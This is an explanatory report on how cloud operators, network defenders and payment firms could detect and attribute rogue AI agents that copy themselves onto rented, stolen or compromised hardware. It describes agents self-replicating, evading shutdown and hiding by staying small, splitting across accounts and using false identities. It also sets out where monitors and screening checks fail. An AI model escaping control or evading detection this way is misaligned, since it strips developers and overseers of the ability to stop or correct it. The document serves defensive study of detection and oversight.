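# Detecting and attributing a rogue AI workload hidden among cloud tenants and compromised machines

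## What a rogue AI workload is and who is in a position to see it

A rogue AI workload is computation that an AI system uses to run or copy itself without authorisation from its developer or from the owner of the machines. The term reflects a concern that an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers, over many steps, towards a goal) could leave the systems where its developer put it and keep itself running elsewhere. To do that, it would need processors, network connections and usually a way to pay. Ordinary cloud customers need the same things, so a defender looking for such a workload mostly has to distinguish between computations that look normal.

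The two main kinds of AI computation are training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour. At each step the hardware runs examples through the model (the forward pass), works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights (the optimiser update). Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs, as when an AI agent is working. It uses only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. Both kinds run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many small calculations at once. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. He therefore builds his plan for monitoring chips around large training runs,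 which a rogue agent does not need.

Other definitions differ slightly. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment" inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines this as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown. According to the paper, the copies' actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, although nobody there oversees them any longer.

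Under the definition above, a workload is rogue if it is unauthorised, whether or not it causes harm. An agent deployed by a ministry that makes bad purchasing decisions within its permitted access is therefore not a rogue workload. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) treats that case as a separate threat, "institutional compromise", and notes that it becomes a rogue workload once the agent starts to acquire outside resources. The definition applies regardless of who started the computation. A criminal may release a self-copying agent on purpose, or an agent may copy itself on its own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counts these as two threats, but a defender who has only noticed a busy GPU cannot yet tell which one it is.

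### Processors, traffic and money

The processors can be rented for a few dollars an hour. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (anyone may download its weights), on two H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller model in the same family ran on one older A100, at $1 to $2 an hour. A cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, or at least seventy-two if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its weights among many specialised parts. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, so storing them alone would take thirteen 80-gigabyte cards, which is consistent with the lower range. At the H100 price above, sixteen cards would rent for roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a day.

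An agent can also operate without its own GPUs. The program that directs it can run on a consumer laptop and send each question over the internet to a commercial provider's model through an API. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day this way, for around $75. Many small software firms spend that much, so the sum would not attract attention.

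An agent that runs its own model produces heavy network traffic when it copies itself and little afterwards. To copy itself to a new machine, an agent running the larger Qwen model has to move about 119 gigabytes of weights, a large transfer on most networks. Once running, the copy outputs text, and five million tokens a day at about four characters each come to about 20 megabytes, less than a short video. An agent that calls a provider's model moves no weights, but each reasoning step sends an encrypted request to an address that the provider publishes or that anyone can look up.

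Money is the least certain of the three. Bollinger and colleagues warn against assuming that an agent would pay for its computing, since it might break into existing infrastructure or misuse an allocation somebody else has paid for. The usefulness of a payment trail therefore depends on where the workload runs.

### Three hosts, and who sees which part

The simplest way to host a rogue AI workload is to rent servers as a cloud tenant, a customer whose software runs on a cloud operator's shared machines. The agent, or a person acting for it, opens an account and pays for the servers. This leaves more records than any other arrangement. The operator has the customer's details, a list of the servers and hours rented, and the volume and destination of traffic, while a card company or other payment firm sees who paid whom and how much.

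Security firms use the term LLMjacking for using someone else's AI model or model account without permission, at their expense. The thief may have stolen a cloud account or a model key, which is a string of characters that a program sends to prove that it may use an account. A cloud account gives the thief control of servers, which could hold a copy of the model's weights. With a model key, the thief gets only the model's answers. The model stays on the provider's hardware, where the provider can log each request and cancel the key. In both cases the activity is recorded under the victim's name, and the first person to notice may be whoever reads the monthly bill.

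A compromised machine is a computer used without its owner's permission after an intrusion. A rogue workload there brings no new customer or payment, only extra electricity use and wear, which the owner bears. To run the model itself, the machine must have suitable GPUs. The owner's security staff are best placed to notice the workload. Air and colleagues list what they could look for: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, newly started inference programs and network scanning. They also point out that large model transfers and inference servers are routine at any company that works with machine learning. Such transfers and servers would be odd on a bakery's web server but ordinary on a university GPU cluster.

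A rogue AI workload can use more than one of these kinds of host at once. The practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed mostly expect a local machine to carry out the agent's actions while a large model in the cloud does its reasoning. The heavy computation then happens at the cloud provider, so the local machine shows no surge in load. The machine's owner might see strange connections without knowing what they are for. The provider would see a customer's requests but wouldn't know whose machine sent them.

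Another observer can monitor the hardware itself, through telemetry or side channels. Telemetry is the readings that hardware or software reports about its own activity, such as how busy a GPU is, how much memory it is using and how much power it draws. These readings are easy to collect, but someone who controls the machine may be able to interfere with the software that passes them on. A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as current or a magnetic field, that an observer can measure without reading the data. For example, a meter on a power cable does not rely on the machine's software, but someone needs physical access to the cable to install it.

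| Observer | Rented cloud tenancy | Stolen account or model key | Compromised machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Customer details, servers, hours, volume and destination of traffic | The same under the victim's name for a cloud account; nothing for a model key used from elsewhere | Nothing, unless it rents out that machine |
| Network defender | Only the agent's contacts with the defender's own network | Unfamiliar use of the organisation's own key or account | File transfers, new programs, scanning, outgoing connections |
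| Hardware-level monitor | Load, memory and power of the GPUs | The same for a cloud account; for a model key, only the provider's GPUs, where many customers' requests mix | The same readings, if somebody has installed a monitor |
| Payment firm | Payer, payee and amount | The victim's usual payment, perhaps larger | Nothing |
| Model's developer | Every request to a model it serves; nothing if the agent runs its own copy | Every request to a model it serves, under the victim's name | Every request to a model it serves; nothing if the agent runs its own copy |

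The worst case for a defender is the bottom right cell, where an agent runs its own copy on somebody else's hardware. Bollinger and colleagues say that a fully local agent leaves almost no external traces, because there is no billing relationship and no third party can see the machine. The operating system does record the agent's files and programs, but only someone with privileged access to that machine can read those records.

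Even observers with a better view can't see everything. Some model providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs, so a record of every request may contain only a count and a time, without the text. Observers also rarely share information with each other. Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combines network, financial and technical evidence for this purpose, and one of their interviewees called voluntary sharing of such data "deeply unlikely" without regulation.

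### What kind, which model, and by whose leave

Suppose a cloud operator finds a rented server whose GPUs have run at a steady load for three weeks. Asking "is this a rogue AI?" combines at least three questions that call for different evidence, though discussions of monitoring often treat them as one.

Telemetry or a side channel may reveal what kind of computation a workload is performing, which is called workload classification. Identifying it as inference rules out cryptocurrency mining and training but leaves a very large number of other workloads, since the industry projections that Bollinger and colleagues cite put inference at about two thirds of all AI computing by 2026. A GPU does the same arithmetic when it runs inference for a rogue agent as when it runs inference for a shopper.

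A developer that serves a model through its own API can look up which model a workload is using. If the workload runs a downloaded copy, somebody has to identify the model by examining the files or studying the outputs. The model found on a machine may not be the one that broke into it. In part of the work by Air and colleagues, agents built on Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen on the target instead. An investigator who correctly identified Qwen on that machine would still not know which model had broken in.

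Hardware measurements cannot show whether a workload is authorised, because authorisation depends on what people have agreed to. The investigator has to ask the account holder, the machine's owner and perhaps the developer. Open-weight models make the question harder. Their developers have already allowed almost anyone to run them, so the remaining test is whether the machine's owner consented. A cloud operator that rented to someone using a false identity did consent in a sense, but to the wrong customer. I know of no clean way to decide whether such a workload counts as authorised, but this may not matter much for detection, since investigators can look for the false identity itself.

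Proposals for monitoring tend to answer one of these questions and leave the others open. Barnett proposes that, if dangerous models existed, monitors either detect prohibited uses, such as work on biological weapons, or verify that chips run only approved models. The second check would pass an approved model running without anyone's instructions. One software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought it "futile" to separate agents from humans by technical traces, and advised treating an agent like any human intruder. That works where the authorisation question is easy to answer, as on a compromised machine, but less well for a paying tenant.

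Attribution means establishing the machine, model, responsible party and cause behind a workload, which requires all three answers and more. Governments would want it early. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and proper attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

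### Whether authorities could find a hidden cluster

METR described rogue replication as a distinct class of threat in 2024, and the debate since has largely been about whether authorities could find and stop such agents. Pessimists argue that an inference cluster can be just a few GPUs in an office, which monitoring designed for training runs would not cover. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records to follow. If copies of an agent also work in small groups with separate accounts, seizing one group does little to help investigators with the next. Barnett concludes that once a dangerous model is public and small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible, and that shutting down a model that spreads by itself could be extraordinarily difficult.

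This argument is about finding every copy and does not show that a hidden population could grow large. Barnett also observes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. An agent that wants thousands of GPUs has to use data centres that operators run, and each extra account, purchase or break-in gives someone another chance to notice it. Authorities might therefore keep such a population small without ever being sure that they had eliminated it.

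Bollinger and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that few providers can run frontier models, so an agent that depends on such a model must send its reasoning through one of those providers. The cybersecurity director quoted earlier called watching traffic to the providers' addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", but this is one practitioner's judgement and no measured detection rate supports it. Bollinger and colleagues also concede that developers' legitimate traffic to these addresses is now so common that volume alone is not a reliable signal.

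The disagreement depends on how capable a model the agent needs. If it needs a frontier model, the providers are a real bottleneck. Another interviewee supported this view, describing models on consumer hardware under $5,000 as "really not that smart". The results of Air and colleagues weaken it. In some of their runs, a 27-billion-parameter model on a single GPU completed the whole sequence of intrusion and copying, and they say high-end consumer cards could run that model. Their targets were easy, though, and surviving for months among alert defenders is harder than copying once.

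If nobody can locate the machines, the remaining options are crude. Vermeer's 2025 paper for RAND explored three with global reach: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent against the rogue system. The first two would damage equipment or cut connections for everyone, as well as for the agent. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, since some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses.

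AI agents have replicated in experiments on test networks. Air and colleagues gave their agents the target's address, planted a single weakness in each target and left out the defences that a real company would have. They think finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside a test. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of loss of control. That statement predates the agent incidents that AI companies disclosed from July onwards. METR judged that agents inside AI companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness they could achieve to increase substantially within months.

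## How large the search is and how many false alarms it produces

A defender searching a cloud fleet for a rogue AI workload needs to know roughly how big the workload is and how many legitimate machines surround it, because the ratio between the two determines how often an alarm is right. At the error rates researchers have measured on GPUs so far, a search for a hundred rogue machines in a large fleet would produce almost entirely false alarms.

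### What it costs to run at three sizes

Air and colleagues ran one copy of the larger Qwen model on two H100s. At that rate, 100 GPUs would hold 50 copies, and 10,000 GPUs, the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, would hold 5,000. One copy can answer several requests at once, so there could be more agents running than copies.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the total draw of an AI data centre at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers and the building also need electricity. That makes about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. The comparison with homes is based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which equates 1.9 gigawatts with about 1.5 million American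 households. The rent is calculated from the $5 to $8 an hour that Air and colleagues give for two H100s.

| | 2 GPUs | 100 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the larger Qwen model | 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Power, including data-centre overheads | 2.8 kW | 140 kW | 14 MW |
| American homes drawing the same power | 2 | 110 | 11,000 |
| Rent per hour | $5–8 | $250–400 | $25,000–40,000 |
| Rent per year | $44,000–70,000 | $2.2–3.5 million | $219–350 million |

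The yearly figures assume that every GPU runs around the clock and is rented at the price a small customer pays. Large customers pay less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million. That is roughly $2 per GPU-hour, but a rogue agent could hardly get that price without posing as a very large company. Prices have also been rising, by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Buying the hardware saves little at first, since an H100 costs about $25,000, close to a year's rent, not including the server.

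A two-GPU workload costs less per year than a software engineer, and a medium-sized company could pay for such a workload for months without noticing. If a tenant used ten thousand GPUs, the operator's sales staff would know that tenant by name.

### The fleet it would hide in

Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that 16 million of them were running, or 12 million if installation takes two quarters instead of one.

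Out of 16 million, 10,000 GPUs are one in 1,600, 100 are one in 160,000, and two are one in eight million. A rogue workload is no easier to detect from total electricity demand. The chips sold up to early 2026 need over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A 10,000-GPU workload would draw 14 megawatts, less than 0.2% of that.

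Nobody has to search all of the world's AI hardware alone. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had roughly 5 million H100-equivalents and Meta about 2.3 million. If these five companies screened their own machines, they would cover most of the world's AI hardware, but not the kind of small office cluster that Barnett worries about.

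These machines do many kinds of legitimate work. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which leaves some 10 million in operation elsewhere. The likely users of those include smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and firms whose models recommend videos, generate images or study proteins.

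There is little data on how much AI computing goes to inference. Epoch AI's reading of reported figures is that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research (including training). Bollinger and colleagues cite a higher share for the industry, two thirds. If inference used between half and two thirds of the whole operating fleet, it occupied 8 to 11 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, but one company's figures and a forecast are a weak basis for a world total.

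Growth is better documented. The stock tripled in 2025. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculates for Epoch AI that in the year to the second quarter of 2026 the stock's raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold and its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the same estimate, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The measure of capacity to run agents counts how many requests a chip could serve at once when an agent already has a long text in memory, so it depends on memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic. Sales surged in 2023, and since 2024 the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

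### Why most alarms would be false

Take a fleet of N workloads, of which a share p are rogue. This share is the base rate, the proportion of rogue workloads before anyone has looked at evidence. A test flags a share r of the rogue workloads, its detection rate, and wrongly flags a share f of the legitimate ones, its false-positive rate. It therefore raises Npr true alarms and N(1 − p)f false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. N appears in every term and cancels, which leaves:

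precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports r = 98.9% and f = 3.06% for a detector of AI training. The paper did not test for rogue inference, so these rates only illustrate what a good GPU test can do. Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 GPUs, each running one workload, and 100 of them are rogue, a base rate of 0.0001. The test flags about 99 of the rogue GPUs and 3.06% of the other 999,900, which is about 30,600. Precision is 99 divided by roughly 30,700, or 0.3%, so investigators would have to open about 310 cases for each rogue GPU they found.

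In Rahman and Tajdari's own evaluation, the same detector had a precision of 97.4%. The formula explains the difference, because their three rates imply that about 54% of the samples they tested were training workloads.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a workload is rogue by r/f, which is about 32 here. The odds were about 1 to 10,000 before the test and are about 1 to 310 after it. A flag is therefore real evidence, but a flagged workload is still very unlikely to be rogue because the starting odds were so low.

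A better detection rate would barely help, because catching all 100 rogue GPUs would add only one true alarm and leave the 30,600 false ones. The false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.01%, some 300 times lower than the measured rate, for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.001% for nine in ten to be correct. The table gives the precision for other numbers of rogue GPUs, with the detection rate r held at 98.9%.

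| Rogue GPUs in a fleet of 1,000,000 | f = 3.06% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 91% | 99% |

For rogue inference, the 3.06% precision is too high an estimate. Even a detector that recognised inference perfectly would flag every legitimate GPU doing inference, because it can't tell whether the work is authorised. If half the fleet does inference, the false-positive rate f for detecting rogue inference is 50%, and precision drops to 0.02%.

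In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits systems for detecting computer break-ins more than the ability to recognise attacks does. He imagined computers that write a million log records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He was also concerned that staff learn to ignore a system that is nearly always wrong, and may then ignore a real alarm.

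Axelsson counted log records, but the choice of what to count affects how much work the false alarms create. Suppose the million GPUs belong to 10,000 accounts of 100 GPUs each, and a single account is rogue. If the same error rates held for whole accounts, the test would produce about 306 false alarms and one true alarm. Precision would still be 0.3%, but a small team could check 306 accounts in a few weeks, which it could not do for 30,600 separate GPUs. An agent could remove this advantage by spreading itself over fifty accounts, but it would need fifty identities and fifty means of payment.

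### Looking at the same machine again

In the worked example, the defender examines each GPU once. Rahman and Tajdari scored their detector on 30-second stretches of readings, and a day contains 2,880 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.06% per stretch, the detector would falsely flag a continuously monitored legitimate GPU about 88 times a day. If the errors were independent, it would flag half of all legitimate GPUs at least once within twelve minutes, and a defender who acted on any single flag would soon suspect the entire fleet.

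Repetition can also help the defender. Suppose the operator acts only when the test flags a GPU in three successive stretches. If errors are independent, a legitimate GPU would meet that condition with a probability of 0.0306 cubed, about 0.003%, while a rogue one would still meet it 97% of the time. The fleet of a million would then produce about 97 true alarms and 29 false ones, and precision would rise from 0.3% to 77% with the same test.

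That result is too optimistic, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A legitimate program that resembles the target at ten o'clock will probably still resemble it at half past ten. Rahman and Tajdari's detector was right at least 98.2% of the time with 15 seconds of readings, and never more than 99.0% of the time with windows of up to two minutes. Some workloads apparently look like the wrong kind throughout the window, because if momentary noise had caused most of the mistakes, eight times as much data should have removed nearly all of them.

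Repeated checks cannot clear legitimate workloads that always resemble a rogue one, and even a small share of these limits precision. If they make up one in 1,000 legitimate workloads, about 1,000 false alarms remain in the example however many checks are run, and precision cannot rise above 9%. To raise it further, an investigator needs a different kind of evidence, such as payment records, whose errors affect different customers.

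### How legitimate growth adds cover

Suppose the number of rogue GPUs stays at 100 while the fleet doubles to two million. The test still raises 99 true alarms, but the false alarms double to about 61,200 and precision falls to 0.16%. To restore the earlier precision, the defender has to halve f. As long as rogue workloads are rare and their number stays fixed, keeping precision constant requires f to shrink in inverse proportion to the fleet's size.

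At 2.6-fold growth a year, the stock doubles about every nine months. A defender who started with f at 0.01% would need to lower it to about 0.0015% after two years to keep even odds. That target is probably too strict, because it is based on growth in computing power, whereas alarms come from machines, and the number of machines to screen is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that the number of Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while their computing power doubled.

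Faster chips help the rogue workload too, though. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300, a recent Nvidia GPU, can serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200, the successor to the H100. Agents that once filled 100 H200s would fit on about 13 GB300s, and the base rate would fall even though the agents did as much work as before. The real advantage may be smaller. When Epoch AI checked its model against an actual system, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The next Nvidia platform should add another factor of about 2.2.

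If the number of rogue workloads grows in proportion to the fleet, the base rate and precision stay the same, but the number of false alarms that people must investigate still grows.

Legitimate customers' behaviour is also changing. Epoch AI reports that demand for coding and AI agents has grown very rapidly in 2026, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. A customer whose agents call a model day and night would stand out less now than in 2024.

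### More data and cheaper investigation

An operator has a good deal of room to lower f by learning what normal use looks like. Rahman and Tajdari worked with 537 runs of legitimate inference and non-AI work, and they say they did not test inference serving for many users at once, which is a model provider's daily business. Nobody could demonstrate a false-positive rate near 0.01% with so few runs. By a common statistical rule, a test that makes no errors in n independent trials has a true error rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that f is under 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 different legitimate workloads without one false flag. A large cloud operator already has that many, though university researchers could not easily collect them.

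However, the operator has only a short history to compare against for many machines, and presumably for many of the customers on them. If total computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year and few chips went out of service, about 62% of the computing power in place in mid-2026 was less than a year old. Past data helps least when a new customer runs an unusual workload, which is how a rented rogue workload would first appear.

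Cheaper investigation reduces the cost of false alarms more directly. If an analyst needs one hour per alarm, checking the 30,600 false alarms from a single sweep of the fleet would take one person about 17 years. If an AI system instead did the first check by reading 100,000 tokens of records per alarm, each check would cost $1.50 at the API price that Bollinger and colleagues assumed ($75 for 5 million tokens), and the whole sweep would cost about $46,000. An operator that rents out a million GPUs earns that much in a minute or two.

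Whether a precision of 0.3% is tolerable, as this estimate suggests, also depends on the automated investigator's own false-positive rate. If it wrongly refers 1% of legitimate cases to human analysts and catches every rogue case, the analysts receive 306 false alarms along with the 99 true ones. That would be a manageable list, about a quarter of it correct. The 1% is an assumption, and it holds only if the investigator uses evidence that the first test did not. An investigator that relies on the same GPU measurements will tend to make the same mistakes. Using the tenant's files and logs instead requires the operator to have the right to open them, and a rogue agent in control of the machine may have written some of their contents.

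Speed is a separate reason to automate. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If a case waits a week in an analyst's queue, the workload may already have copied itself elsewhere.

### Whether staying hidden keeps a rogue AI small

Precision measures how much effort investigators waste for each success. A defender who mainly wants to know whether any rogue workload is present can do quite well with a poor test if the workload is large.

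Suppose the operator can investigate only 1% of the alarms from a sweep, chosen at random, and that an investigation always reveals the truth. With 100 rogue GPUs in the million, the operator would investigate about 307 alarms and have a 63% chance of finding at least one rogue GPU. With two rogue GPUs, the chance is 2%. With 10,000, the operator is almost certain to find one, because about 99 of the 402 alarms investigated would come from rogue GPUs. An agent that wants to go undetected therefore has a reason to use few GPUs. Its bills and account records also grow with the number of GPUs, which gives it another reason to stay small.

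Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A GPU shortage makes it even harder for a rogue workload to grow, because a large anonymous order attracts attention and the owner of a hijacked cluster is likely to notice the loss sooner.

The argument is sound as far as size goes, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Finding one rogue GPU may not lead to the other 99 if they run under separate accounts, as Barnett fears. If the operator swept its fleet every week and checked a fresh random 1% of the alarms each time, a two-GPU workload would also have an even chance of surviving for about eight months. In that time it could copy itself many times, at an hour or less per copy, if it had somewhere to put the copies. Nobody has established how many GPUs an agent needs to do serious harm, though Air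 and colleagues' smallest successful agent ran on one.

The size an agent can safely reach also grows with the fleet unless the operator investigates more cases. If the fleet doubles and the operator still investigates 307 cases per sweep, those cases make up only 0.5% of the alarms, and an agent using 200 GPUs faces the same 63% risk that an agent using 100 faced before.

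## Screening cloud accounts by identity, payment and usage

A cloud operator has many records about a tenant before it measures any GPU activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) lists what operators already collect and how easily a customer could falsify it. It reports that customers can fake much of the personal information but can hardly alter the record of which hardware they rented and for how long. An operator may therefore know how much computing a tenant bought but not who is responsible for the workload, because the identifying details are the easiest to forge.

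The table lists six checks, roughly in the order an operator can make them. The right-hand column gives the reasons each check proves little on its own.

| Check | What a rogue tenant would have to falsify | What an honest start-up can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up identity | A name and contact details; under stricter rules, a company and its owners | A company three weeks old, with no website and a founder abroad |
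| Payment method | The right to use a card, bank account or wallet | A founder's personal card, or free credits and no payment history |
| Quota request | A reason for wanting GPUs | A request for eight H100s in the first week |
| Billing pattern | Nothing: it can only change what it really uses | Almost no spending, then GPUs running day and night |
| Control-plane log | Nothing in the operator's own copy | Scripts that create and delete machines at all hours |
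| Outbound traffic | Little: encryption hides the content but not the volume or destination | One large model download, then constant calls to model providers |

### Identity at sign-up

Anyone can usually open a cloud account with an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The cloud provider also records the internet address, device, language and time zone. Software can supply all of these details, and criminals already use it for this. Some attackers build automated registration systems to get around billing limits and safety restrictions on commercial AI platforms, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which summarises a report by the security firm Mandiant.

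Banks must ask for much more under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. A customer would give proof of incorporation, a tax number and lists of directors and board members. Key staff and beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least 25% of it) would give their date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. The provider would check the answers against government registries and ask what the computing was for.

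An AI system is not a legal person, so it couldn't complete that form truthfully. It would need a stolen identity, a shell company, which exists on paper but does no business, or a human willing to lend a name. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagined a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They wanted operators to make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

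Shell companies are hard to identify because a real start-up in its first month also exists mostly on paper. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule, due to begin in January 2024, would help by making companies report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of that help for an American operator checking an American customer.

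Resellers add another gap in screening. A reseller rents machines in bulk and rents them out to its own customers, so the operator sees one large, well-documented account and may know nothing about the tenants behind it. Egan and Heim propose that operators investigate sub-lessors "where relevant", but such an investigation depends on the reseller having checked its customers and being willing to share what it found.

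### What a payment reveals

Two H100s, enough for one copy of the larger Qwen model, cost about $120 to $190 a day to rent. A stolen card could cover that for a while, but the charges would reach $3,600 to $5,800 in a month, and most cardholders would notice. When the cardholder disputes the charge, the cloud operator loses the money and has good reason to close the account. A rogue workload relying on stolen cards would therefore need a steady supply of them, and an operator can easily link several accounts that pay with cards later reported stolen.

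When a customer pays in cryptocurrency, there is no cardholder to dispute the charge. Several smaller GPU rental firms accept it, and a program can hold a wallet without a bank's approval. But most cryptocurrencies record every transfer in a public ledger, so an investigator can follow the coins from the rental firm back through earlier addresses, often to an exchange that has checked a customer's identity. In June 2021 the FBI recovered about 64 of the 75 bitcoins that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to a ransomware gang. The FBI traced the coins through the ledger, but could seize them only because it had also obtained the wallet's private key.

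Investigators who trace payments tend to find an account, and sometimes money, before they find the culprit. A card leads to its owner, who may be a victim. A company's bank account leads to the directors the bank checked, who may have sold the use of their names. But a payment record can link accounts that otherwise have nothing in common. If an agent has spread itself over fifty tenancies and funded them from one wallet, finding the wallet may expose all fifty.

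### Quota requests and bills

Operators usually give a new account a small GPU allowance, or none, and the customer must ask for more. Staff can review the account at that point, but how closely they look depends on the size of the request. Egan and Heim note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars normally go through a sales team, partly because GPUs are scarce and customers have to reserve them in advance. A request for two GPUs may need only a form and a sentence about the intended use, and a rogue tenant could easily give a false but plausible one, such as "testing a customer-service assistant".

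After that, operators can use billing records to compare a tenant's stated purpose with the hardware and hours used. Heim and colleagues suggest treating a customer's declaration as a reference point and following up when the usage does not fit it. A tenant who declared a weekly batch job but runs GPUs continuously would warrant a follow-up. This comparison cannot reveal who controls an AI agent if the tenant declared one, because the usage matches the declaration either way.

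Sudden jumps in spending are the easiest billing signal to automate, but a malfunctioning legitimate program can also cause them. In one Mandiant case, a company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted the company's business transactions. There was no attacker, and the agent belonged to the company that was paying for it, so this was not a rogue AI workload. To someone watching the bill, though, it would look very much like a hijacked account.

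At $75 a day, which Bollinger and colleagues estimated for a very active agent, a careful rogue agent would take almost two years to spend $50,000. A spending alarm set to catch the accounting agent within minutes would never detect it. Spending alarms are still worth having because they stop accidents and hurried thieves, but a low false-alarm rate on such events is little evidence of how many quiet tenants the operator has missed.

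### Commands, traffic and buyers that are programs

The control plane is the part of a cloud service that accepts commands to create, change and delete machines. Its log records which key sent each command, when, and from what internet address. A tenant can delete its own copy of the log but not the operator's. The log is good evidence when an account has an established owner, because new activity can be compared with past use. If a firm in Leeds has used one region for three years and its key suddenly starts GPU servers in six others, somebody has probably stolen the key. This comparison isn't possible for a new tenant, which has no past use on record.

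The fact that no human ever appears to use an account is a weak sign of a rogue AI, because engineers have long used scripts to start servers when demand rises and stop them when it falls. The sign is getting weaker as companies let AI agents buy things. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes that let a software agent pay with a card that its owner has authorised.

The formula from the previous section shows that the lack of a human operator quickly loses value as a clue when programs run more of the honest accounts. Suppose, using invented figures, that one account in 10,000 is rogue and a program runs every rogue account. If programs also run 1% of honest accounts, learning that an account has no human operator raises the odds that it is rogue from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If programs run half of honest accounts, the odds rise only to about 1 in 5,000. It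 is more useful to check whether a named person or company authorised the program to buy. The payment schemes may help with that if they keep a verifiable record of the owner's consent.

Outbound traffic is more useful when the workload attacks other machines or copies itself elsewhere. An operator can see a tenant's machines probing thousands of addresses for weaknesses, and the owners of those addresses complain. Honest start-ups rarely generate such complaints. An agent that copies itself must send out its weights, and operators meter outgoing data because they often charge for it. A start-up that moves its model to a cheaper provider sends the same amount, though usually only once. If the agent does neither, its traffic consists of small encrypted messages, which look the same whether it is writing software for a client or working for itself.

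### Cryptomining as a precedent

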